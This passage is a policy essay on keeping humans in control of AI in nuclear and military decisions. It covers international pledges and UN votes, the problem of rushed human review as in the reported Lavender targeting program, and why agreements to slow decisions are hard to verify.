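China joined in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months. A month before the Lima agreement, a Biden memo had prohibited the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for a step like the Lima statement, call it valuable but say much work remains. The statement is narrower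 than the American promise of 2022, which also covered the information that reaches the president.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring funding for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

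Mexico proposed a UN resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-weapon states voted for it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). In the committee vote a few weeks earlier, the eight opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

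Three governments voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), although they had already announced the principle behind it. But the resolution went well beyond the launch decision to cover whole command systems, and it opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Britain and France did not oppose a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. They probably objected more to outside rules for nuclear weapons than to discussing AI.

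In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. The agreement is broader than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In Geneva the same month, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. They got an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so one country's refusal was enough to keep the word out.

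### A human in control with no time

Each of these pledges would allow a president to decide in thirty seconds. Even if the staff had used up nearly all the warning time, the president would still make the decision, and the government would have kept its promise.

Conventional targeting has the same problem. Suppose ten officers each work a twelve-hour shift checking targets that software has proposed. A person approves every strike however many targets there are, but the officers have 72 minutes to check each one if there are 100 and about seven if there are 1,000.

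Chatham House mentions reports that Israeli officers lacked the time to verify recommendations from Lavender, a program that identified suspected militants in Gaza. One officer told +972 Magazine, which revealed the program in 2024, that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account and said its analysts check targets independently.

It also matters what the system does if the human does nothing. If it launches unless somebody stops it within a minute, an officer too confused to act has in effect approved the launch, whereas if it needs a positive order, the same confusion leads to delay. The American law's phrase "positive human action" covers this, but not how long the person should have or what evidence they should see.

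Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A government could, for example, set a minimum time for reviewing a warning or require officers to look at the raw sensor data. It could also require staff to spend any minutes that software saves on checking. Such rules do no harm when an alarm is false. In a real attack they could lead to the loss of some missiles, which would matter much less to a country with submarines at sea.

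### Restraint that nobody can check

Sceptics think agreements to slow down decisions favour the side that cheats. Satellites can't show how much checking is built into a rival's warning system, and even if inspectors saw a slow version of the software, its owner could install a fast one after they left. On this view, an honest government would give up speed and discover only during a war that its rival had kept it.

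Inspections could also reveal how to attack the country being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can carry this risk. Warning software is an extreme case, since a rival that studied the code might learn how to fool it. Trust is also low. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

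The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge germ weapons programme. But it is hard to find a crisis in which the programme gave Moscow an advantage. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. Soviet cheating did it little harm for the same reason that deciding more slowly does little harm to a country with a secure second-strike capability.

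Perry World House thinks people overstate some of the obstacles to agreement. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years even if AI models change every few months. Much military AI comes from private companies, so some of the standards for testing it are already public, and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

Neither point solves the problem of hidden software settings, so some measures have better prospects than others. If a navy's drones breached an agreed distance, cameras would record the first violation. A government that secretly shortened its checks on missile warnings might never be caught, and a rival without survivable forces would take a real risk by trusting it.
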